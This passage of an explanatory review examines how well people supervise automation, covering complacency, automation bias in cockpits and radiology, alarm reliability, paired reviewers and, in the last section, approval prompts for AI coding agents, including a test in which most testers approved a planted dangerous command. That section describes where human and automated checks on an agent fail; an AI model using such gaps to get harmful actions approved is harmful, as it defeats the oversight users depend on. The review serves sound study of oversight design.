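where k is the cost of one check, λ is the number of failures per hour, and C is the cost of each hour that a failure goes unnoticed. The formula balances the time spent on checks against the damage from failures, which last for half an interval on average before someone finds them.

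Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check takes one minute, the system fails once in 150 hours, and each hour of an unnoticed failure is as bad as losing 20 hours of work. The best interval between checks is then half an hour. If the system fails only once in 15,000 hours, the best interval is five hours. A supervisor who checks every two hours is therefore complacent with the less reliable system and overcautious with the more reliable one. But a supervisor who follows the ideal schedule for the more reliable system will discover a failure two and a half hours late on average, and an accident investigator might well call her complacent.

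How often the supervisor should check depends on how much damage a failure would do. If an unnoticed failure of the better system did 100 times as much damage per hour, the supervisor should again check every half-hour. It also depends on whose losses are counted. An employee who reviews automated loan decisions loses time with every check, but the applicants bear most of the harm from a wrong decision, so the amount of checking that is reasonable from her point of view may be far too little from theirs.

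This standard is hard to apply outside the laboratory. Nobody knows a new system's failure rate well, and a software update can change it suddenly. A quick check will also miss some failures. Even in the laboratory, researchers need to specify how important each task is. The 1993 experiment found that people with a constant routine missed more failures, but to call them complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense, we would have to know how serious a missed malfunction was compared with a mistake in tracking or fuel management.

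An employer or regulator can avoid the calculation by setting a rule, for example that an operator must look at a reading every 15 minutes. Breaches are then easy to spot. But a rule that demands far more checks than seem useful gives people a reason to comply without paying attention, like the operators Bainbridge described who wrote down numbers without noticing what they were.

### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

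A supervisor who notices a failure still has to understand it. She needs what researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The operator at the waterworks has to see that the chlorine reading is low, understand that the cause is a stuck pump and not a rise in demand, and foresee when badly treated water will reach people's homes. Gouraud and colleagues report that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, in a 1995 paper, defined the out-of-the-loop problem as the loss of one or more of these three levels of awareness.

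Each level depends on the one below it, so a failure to see something can cause errors at every level above it. The crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 were concentrating on a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, and they didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly losing height. It crashed in clear weather. More checking by itself might not have prevented the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the pilots there selected the wrong units for the descent, which made it far too steep. The units appeared only on the selection button, not on the display, so a pilot could have read the number correctly and still misunderstood what the aircraft was about to do.

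Automation can weaken awareness even in people who are paying attention. Someone who controls a process by hand has to plan, choose and carry out each action, so she knows what she did and what should result, whereas someone monitoring it only has to scan the display and compare it with what she remembers as normal. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. In another, controllers who monitored traffic took longer to answer questions about it, and remembered less of it as the traffic increased.

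Supervisors may also spend the time that automation frees thinking about something other than the task. Casner and Schooler asked pilots in a simulator what they were thinking about during the approach to landing. With more automation and no need to handle the controls, the pilots thought more about unrelated matters, when they could have been planning the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency and mind-wandering are connected, but say researchers don't yet know whether people's minds wander because they trust the automation, or whether they come to rely on it because their minds have already wandered.

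The out-of-the-loop problem remains hard to measure, and explanations based on it can become circular, as can those based on complacency. For example, someone might say that a pilot recovered slowly from a failure because he was out of the loop, and give the slow recovery as proof. Researchers avoid this by testing awareness separately, such as by asking people questions about the situation before anything goes wrong. Accident and incident reports rarely include such a test. In one set of incident reports to NASA, 77% of the cases where over-reliance on automation was suspected involved a probable failure of vigilance. But someone had already judged that these pilots relied on automation too much, and the reports leave out flights on which equally trusting pilots had no trouble.

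### Whether more automation makes failures worse

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked properly, but led to worse performance when it failed. Christopher Wickens, one of the researchers, named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The pattern is consistent with automation weakening supervisors' awareness and leaving them less prepared for failures.

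More automation can still be better despite this trade-off. Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that extra automation raises performance in a normal hour from 90 to 95 but lowers it in an hour with a failure from 70 to 40. The extra automation is worthwhile on average unless more than one hour in seven contains a failure. If a point lost during a failure matters 1,000 times as much as a point gained in routine work, that limit falls to about one hour in 6,000. A designer therefore needs to know how often the system fails and how bad the failures are, which can't be learned from the average laboratory effect.

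Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the effect holds in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested it with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, and did not find the predicted trade-off. Their doubts had grown over two decades of simulator research, and in 2018 they gave a talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*.

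Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation) that the nuclear study hadn't properly tested their claim. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between better performance in routine work and worse performance when the automation fails, so a convincing test needs automation that clearly helps in routine work. If the extra automation makes little difference even when it works, operators have little reason to rely on it, and its failure shouldn't hurt them much. A study can also miss a real effect because it has too few participants, which is often the case in simulator studies.

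These objections are fair, but they don't establish that the lumberjack effect applies to nuclear plants. Professional crews may be better protected than laboratory volunteers because they know the process, have written procedures and colleagues, and can often check one instrument against another. The evidence for the effect is better for simple tasks than for trained crews in full control rooms, where researchers still need to run tests with automation that helps and then fails.

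Other control-room research suggests that professionals aren't completely protected from losing awareness. Tao (2021) studied automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that operators using a high level of automation performed well and had a lower workload, but were less aware of the situation. This supports the idea that good performance can hide a loss of awareness, but it doesn't establish that the operators would have handled a failure badly.

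A display that shows clearly what the automation is doing might restore some of that awareness. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits from such displays when the automation controlled individual components of a plant. A further experiment, in which the automation carried out the steps of a procedure, did not replicate them. They therefore warned against assuming that the transparency principle works for automation that acts more like an agent. A supervisor can probably see at a glance why a valve has closed, but would find it harder to follow why software has carried out a long sequence of actions, even if the display lists each one.

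### Drivers in partly automated cars

Partial automation has brought supervisory control to ordinary drivers. A car with level 2 automation can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies that compared driving with level 2 automation to manual driving. The studies had 1,482 participants in total, with 19 studies on real roads and 22 in simulators.

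Vasta and Biondi found that drivers looked away from the road and other relevant areas more when the automation was on. The average difference was 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73), a medium effect by the usual convention. They found no sign that journals had published only the positive results. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, where a driver may be checking the automation itself, so Vasta and Biondi also analysed glances to different areas separately. Drivers still looked more at other places off the road and less at the road ahead.

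The evidence that drivers do more unrelated tasks, such as texting, when automation is on is weaker. The average effect was 0.28, but it came mostly from simulators, where the effect was 0.76 in only three samples. On real roads it was 0.11, which was not statistically significant, and there were signs of publication bias. The on-road average may hide differences between drivers. In one road study with 32 people, automation made no difference overall, but drivers already used to such systems did more unrelated tasks when it was on. A study of 23 drivers found a similar effect of experience. These results are consistent with trust growing with use, although both studies were small.

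Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away to relieve the boredom of supervising. But they found no overall difference in mental workload between supervising the car and driving it, which complicates this explanation. Perhaps supervising is less demanding when drivers keep their eyes on the road, and looking around brings their workload back up. Or supervising may be about as demanding as driving, and drivers look away because they trust the automation. These explanations are hard to separate because the measures of workload disagree and can be ambiguous. For example, researchers usually take a slow response to a test signal as a sign of high workload, but it can also mean that the workload is so low that the driver has stopped paying attention.

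Drivers who look away more don't necessarily miss more hazards. US government guidelines on distraction concern single glances of more than two seconds and tasks that take the driver's eyes off the road for more than 12 seconds in total, and we can't tell from an average in standard deviations how often drivers exceeded these limits. In one simulator study, drivers using automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what other traffic was about to do, so drivers can put some of their spare attention to good use. The meta-analysis is good evidence that drivers watch the road less under partial automation, but it doesn't measure how many failures or hazards they miss as a result.

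### Pilots supervising alone

Two pilots in a cockpit can check each other as well as the aircraft. Aviation companies and researchers are considering flights on which one pilot handles the cruise while the other takes a long rest, or a single pilot flies from take-off to landing. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026) explains that this could make supervision harder because the pilot would spend more time monitoring automation. He might not notice that he was tired or had lost track of the flight, and he would have no colleague to notice it for him.

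The review describes ways for the aircraft to check the pilot instead. Software could look for illogical control inputs, but a pilot supervising a highly automated flight makes few inputs, so the software could miss a slow decline. Head-worn sensors could measure the brain's activity or blood flow, and cameras could track blinking and eye movements. Most of the research behind these measures used basic laboratory tasks, and the review warns against assuming that the results apply in a cockpit. The review doesn't test whether a lone pilot with such a monitor would notice failures as reliably as a crew of two. The monitor would also be another automated system that usually reports nothing wrong, and a pilot who trusts it may stop checking his own fitness to fly.

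## Judging the recommendations a system gives

Many automated systems only recommend what to do and leave the decision to a person. For example, a doctor might plan to give a patient 40 mg of a drug, then see that the software recommends 60 mg. She now checks the patient's notes for reasons to give more, and may not look for reasons to give less. She settles on 50 mg because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The recommendation also makes it harder for her to disagree, because overriding the software takes time and, if the patient does badly, colleagues will ask why she ignored it.

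Automated advice is useful only if it sometimes changes decisions. Researchers call it automation bias when someone follows the advice, or relies on the absence of a warning, instead of examining the evidence. A person makes a commission error by acting on a wrong prompt, and an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Omission errors resemble the complacency described in the previous section, whereas in a commission error the person is paying attention to the system and is misled by it.

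### Students and pilots with a fallible aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's advice. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the method. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

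Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

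All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction, and almost a quarter followed all six. The aid still helped overall, because students who had it gained about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it was silent or wrong. On these figures, it would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about one event in five. That assumes people would have kept using it in the same way and that all events mattered equally, but in a real cockpit the events the computer gets wrong could easily be the dangerous ones.

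The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports Skitka's explanations that people take the path of least effort, work less hard when they share a job, and defer to a computer as they would to an authority.

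Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly a simulated route on which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed somewhat more than half of the failures that no warning announced. Unlike the student experiment, this one had no group working without automation, so we can't tell how many of these failures the pilots would have missed anyway. To test for commission errors, the experimenters showed the pilots a false message that an engine was on fire, having reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

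Some of these pilots remembered seeing other indicators of the fire that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this a phantom memory. She suggests that experience can work against pilots here, since they see what they expect to see. Phantom memories are also a problem for anyone who investigates an incident by asking overseers what they checked.

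### Failing to look, or discounting what one sees

People might follow wrong advice because they never look at the evidence against it, or because they look at it but give it too little weight. A designer can put the evidence in front of people who don't look, but that won't help those who discount it.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations by asking 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer indicated that one engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told the students how reliable each source was, varied the figures, and asked which engine they would shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no clear preference when both were equally reliable. She concluded that people make commission errors because they don't check, rather than because they discount what they find.

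This is weaker evidence than it seems. The students only had to compare two percentages, and nothing was at stake. The pilots in the simulator had also given a sensible answer on paper, but they acted differently in the cockpit.

Time probably matters as well. Mosier describes a later study in which pilots who saw conflicting indicators checked more information and took longer to make a diagnosis. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and were wrong more often.

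Overseers can make omission errors without being careless. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and the usual corrections, more training or new procedures, which leave some causes untouched. One such cause is that a fault is less likely when the software leaves a case unmarked. The invented overseer from the section on rare faults has a d′ of 2.5, faces faults in 2% of cases, and considers misses and false alarms equally bad. Without help, she makes the fewest mistakes with a criterion that catches only 38% of faults. If software marks 90% of the faults and 10% of the normal cases for her, a marked case has a 16% chance of being a fault, and an unmarked one about 0.2%. If she adjusts her criterion correctly to each group, she will catch 72% of the marked faults and only 12% of the unmarked ones.

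She now catches about 66% of all faults, so the software has helped a lot. But she has become almost useless at catching the faults it misses, even though her reasoning is correct. An employer who wants her to catch them has to make missing one count much more against her than a false alarm, or give the unmarked cases to someone who doesn't know they are unmarked.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

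Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether wrong suggestions would sway radiologists even when they were looking directly at the evidence. Twenty-seven radiologists gave 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a finding is. They saw suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

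| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced mammogram readers were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. They were best at resisting wrong suggestions that exaggerated the danger. *Automation Bias in Mammography* reports that inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 and very experienced readers 1.2 on the researchers' measure of how far such suggestions swayed people.

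The drop from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it compares radiologists given wrong advice with those given right advice, not with those working alone. Right advice presumably raised the 80% figure. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the experiment measured how people respond to what they believe is an AI product, not how they use a deployed one. Three wrong suggestions in ten is a lot for a product that hospitals would buy. Radiologists might trust a more accurate product more, and would see its errors less often.

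In a small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% of cases as normal without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

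Experts may resist a mark at a particular spot more easily than a suggested grade, because they can look at the spot and see a harmless widening of the artery. But each of these figures is based on only 30 readings, so the result for the experts could also be luck.

### Chatbots and biased advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that chatbots could make automation bias worse, because fluent language conveys more confidence than an answer deserves, but it found no study that had tested this directly. Some experiments show that doctors follow a chatbot's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT-4o on six written cases. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73% on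 average, against 85% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 23 percentage points. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The model is now more than two years old, and newer ones make fewer such errors, but that is little evidence of how doctors respond to the errors that remain.

Professionals may also follow unfair advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased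 by gender, though their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested that they needed guidance on when to override the advice.

Discrimination is harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis. Someone who sees a single rejected loan application usually can't tell that the software discriminates, because the rejection looks reasonable on its own and the pattern appears only across many decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore distinguish correcting individual outputs in real time from monitoring how a system behaves in aggregate, which includes checking whether its decisions are fair to different groups. An employer who relies only on case-by-case review is unlikely to catch discrimination, however conscientious the reviewers are.

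### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice. In the mammography experiment, 18% to 20% of ratings were wrong even when the suggestion was right.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible if people start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

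Rejecting good advice is often the more expensive mistake, because a decent system gives far more good advice than bad. Suppose the system is wrong in a share w of cases. The overseer corrects a share r of its wrong recommendations and spoils a share f of its right ones. She makes the decisions more accurate only if

r × w > f × (1 − w)

In a hypothetical example, if a system is wrong in 5% of cases and an overseer corrects 60% of those errors, she improves the overall results only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 3% of the correct recommendations. If the system's error rate falls to 1% and she still corrects 60% of the errors, that limit falls to about 0.6%. An overseer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from improving the results to making them worse only because the system got better.

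We can apply this to the mammography figures if we assume that they describe the 40 images after the trust-building ones. The suggestions were right for 70% of those images. Overall, the inexperienced readers would have been right for about 62%, the moderately experienced for about 64% and the very experienced for about 71%. Most of the radiologists would therefore have done better to accept every suggestion, including the 12 wrong ones. But the researchers chose the error rate for the experiment, so this isn't a recommendation to accept every suggestion in practice.

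### When a person and a system do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI performed. On average, people performed better with the AI than without it, but the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone.

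The combination of a person and an AI beat either alone when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. The combination also tended to do worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, such as classifying images. Results were significantly better on tasks where people created something, such as a text, though far fewer experiments tested these.

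A simple model can explain why it matters who is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better party's estimates are typically off by 10 and the other's by 20, that their errors are independent, and that people always move 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. If the person is better, the combined error is

√(0.7² × 10² + 0.3² × 20²) ≈ 9.2

which beats 10. If the software is better, the error is

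√(0.7² × 20² + 0.3² × 10²) ≈ 14.3

which is much worse than the software alone. The best possible mix would have an error of 8.9 in both cases, but to reach it the person would have to move 20% of the way towards the weaker software and 80% of the way towards the stronger one. People need to know how good they are compared with the system, and often they don't.

Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found something like this with 50 doctors and the chatbot GPT-4. Doctors who could use it scored 76% on difficult cases and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the latter group. The doctors had access to better answers than their own and made little use of them. (The researchers wrote the prompts for the chatbot working alone, so part of its lead may reflect skilled prompting.)

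Oversight may still be useful despite these results. Gaube and colleagues describe three things it might achieve. The overseer could take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or form a team with it that performs better than either alone. The meta-analysis tests only the last of these, which is the most demanding, and it measures average accuracy. An overseer who slightly lowers the average but prevents an occasional disaster may be well worth having, though someone has to show that she does prevent it.

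### Explanations, confidence scores and other remedies

Explanations from the system have done little to help people tell good advice from bad. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers varied how much explanation came with the suggestions and tried priming the radiologists to think well or badly of AI, but the radiologists' diagnoses still followed both correct and incorrect suggestions. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

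Some results are better. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a gain, but the study had only four readers. An explanation should help most when it makes an error easy to see, for example by pointing to a spot on a scan where there is plainly nothing wrong. A plausible explanation of a wrong answer makes the error harder to see.

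Confidence scores have the more modest purpose of showing people where to direct their effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software gives a confidence score of 60% in a tenth of cases and 97% in the rest, and that these scores match its accuracy exactly. In 1,000 cases it makes 67 errors, 40 of them in the 100 low-scoring cases. An overseer who checks only those 100 cases can catch up to 60% of the errors, but she will miss the 27 in the high-scoring cases. The method fails if the scores are poorly matched to the software's accuracy.

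Even good confidence scores may not be enough to improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that scores helped people to trust the AI more when it was likely to be right, but didn't make the decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people must also know something the AI doesn't. Otherwise, an overseer who sees that the AI is unsure has no better answer to use instead.

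Another option is to have people decide before they see the advice. This keeps the advice from directing their search and records what they thought on their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with other designs that make people stop and think. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with explanations, but liked the designs less. But in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. By the inequality above, having people decide first is therefore worthwhile when the system is often wrong, but not when it rarely is.

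Telling people to check a system's recommendations does very little to reduce errors. In a second experiment, Skitka told some students that they had to verify every instruction from the aid, and showed half of all the students the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. A warning about automation bias did reduce commission errors, a result discussed in a later section on training.

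The evidence that accountability helps people supervise automation is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. But careful people may both feel accountable and check more, so the correlation doesn't show that making people feel accountable would help. In another experiment by the same group, students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Perhaps the instruction didn't help the professional pilots because they already felt responsible for the aircraft.

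### Adding a second reviewer

If one person misses errors, an obvious step is to add another, as the AI Act does for some biometric identifications. How much this helps depends on whether both miss the same errors. If each misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, they jointly miss

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer adds nothing. Their misses are probably correlated, because some errors are hard for anyone to see, and two people who have read the same wrong recommendation are likely to be misled in the same direction.

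The formula also assumes that people work as carefully together as they do alone. Skitka's report cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. If sharing the job raises each reviewer's misses from 20% to 30%, and the correlation is 0.5, the two together miss 19.5%, so the employer pays two people for about the same result as one working alone.

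Skitka and Mosier tested this with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and the other helped to monitor while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other work. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published version, also reports that teams and solo performers were equally likely to miss events the aid hadn't announced.

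Sample size alone probably doesn't explain why the study found no difference between pairs and individuals. If two students had monitored independently, each missing 31% of the six events, together they would have missed about 0.6 events, compared with about 1.9 for one student. A study of 48 pairs and 48 individuals would almost certainly have detected a difference that large. It could have missed a smaller benefit, however, and the multiplication problems gave the second student less chance to help.

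Dietlind Cymek found a similar result in *Redundant Automation Monitoring: Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, If Everyone Turns a Blind Eye* (2018). People who monitored an automated process with a partner checked it less than people who monitored it alone. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the human partner with a robot. Forty-two people looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, and half of them received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched the boards for about the same time, so the people working after the robot may have paid less attention. This supports Skitka's idea that people slacken with a machine as they do with a colleague, although someone who has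 seen the robot do well also has good reason to expect fewer defects.

All of these pairs worked on the same material at the same time or knew that a partner had checked it. An employer can reduce the correlation by having the second reviewer decide without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. This takes longer, and the employer needs a rule for when the two disagree. If either reviewer can stop a decision and each wrongly objects to 5% of correct ones, together they will stop almost 10% of correct decisions. If both must object to stop a decision, adding the second reviewer makes it more likely that a wrong decision gets through.

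## Alarms, approval requests and the number of systems one person can supervise

Bainbridge concluded that monitoring requires an alarm, because people can't watch a quiet display for long. The overseer can then do other work or supervise other machines until an alarm goes off. But faults are so rare among normal cases that most alarms are false, even with a very good detector.

### Why most alarms are false

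Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector checks 100,000 cases and one in 1,000 contains a fault. It catches 99% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of the normal cases. That is a d′ of about 4.7, much better than any of the invented overseers in earlier sections. It flags 99 of the 100 faults, but also 999 of the 99,900 normal cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are true, or about 9%. This share is the positive predictive value:

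PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where p is the prevalence of faults, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate.

Catching every fault would raise the PPV only to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the designer makes the same detector stricter, so that only 0.1% of normal cases set it off, nearly half of the alarms are true, but the detector misses about six of the 100 faults instead of one.

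Only one of the nearly 99,000 cases that the original detector does not flag is a fault. An overseer will therefore learn from experience that its alarms are usually false and that the absence of an alarm is safe to rely on.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on another task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. Most of the others answered either nearly all of the alarms or hardly any.

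Matching is a poor strategy when the overseer cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If she answers 9% of the invented detector's alarms, she ignores 91% of the faults it found. She would do better to answer every alarm if ignoring a true one is more than about ten times as bad as responding to a false one, and otherwise to answer none.

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. People comply with it when they act on its alarms, and rely on it when they take no action while it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, and missed faults should reduce reliance. An overseer who relies less on the system checks the raw data more often, which takes time from her other work but might catch a fault.

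The two effects are not completely separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that tended to miss faults seemed to affect only reliance, but one that tended to give false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more. Perhaps people notice false alarms more easily and conclude that the whole system is bad.

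Experienced professionals may cope better with false alarms. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings, issued to working controllers, that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They could tell true alerts from false ones because they had their own view of the traffic, which an overseer who relies only on the alarm lacks.

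### Drug alerts and alarm floods

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and unusual doses. In the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Researchers often blame this on alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that didn't matter.

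But an override isn't necessarily a mistake. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that doctors overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers examined a sample of these overrides and judged 53% appropriate. Many were therefore inappropriate, but the proportion couldn't have been worked out from the override rate alone.

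Alarms can also overwhelm people even when every one is correct. The EEMUA 191 guide and the ISA-18.2 standard for process plants treat about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for an operator in normal running, and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. Floods tend to come at the worst time, when something has failed, because one failure disturbs temperatures, pressures and levels in connected equipment, and each disturbance sets off its own alarm.

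An alarm flood happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. In the 11 minutes before an explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that many of the alarms were unnecessary and that the warnings of the real problem got lost among them. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut. Each operator's share of the alarms was more than ten times the rate that counts as a flood, so more careful operators probably wouldn't have coped much better.

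### Approval requests from AI agents

AI coding agents change software and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for permission first. An agent that asks before every action is like an alarm with a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. The positive predictive value (PPV) of its requests is the share of actions that are dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the developer sees 999 harmless requests for each one she should refuse.

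Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous action and no others approves 99.9% of prompts, while someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. The contrast with plans doesn't prove carelessness either, because a developer may reject a plan when she would rather do the job another way, but has little reason to reject a harmless command that lists the files in a folder.

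To measure how carefully people review approval requests, researchers have to plant dangerous ones and count how many people refuse. Anthropic hired a research vendor to run such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

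The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), but the comparison covers only hit rates, so we also need to know how often the check blocks harmless commands.

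The experiment also suggests that a person might add little to such a check. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful requests, but this experiment didn't test that.

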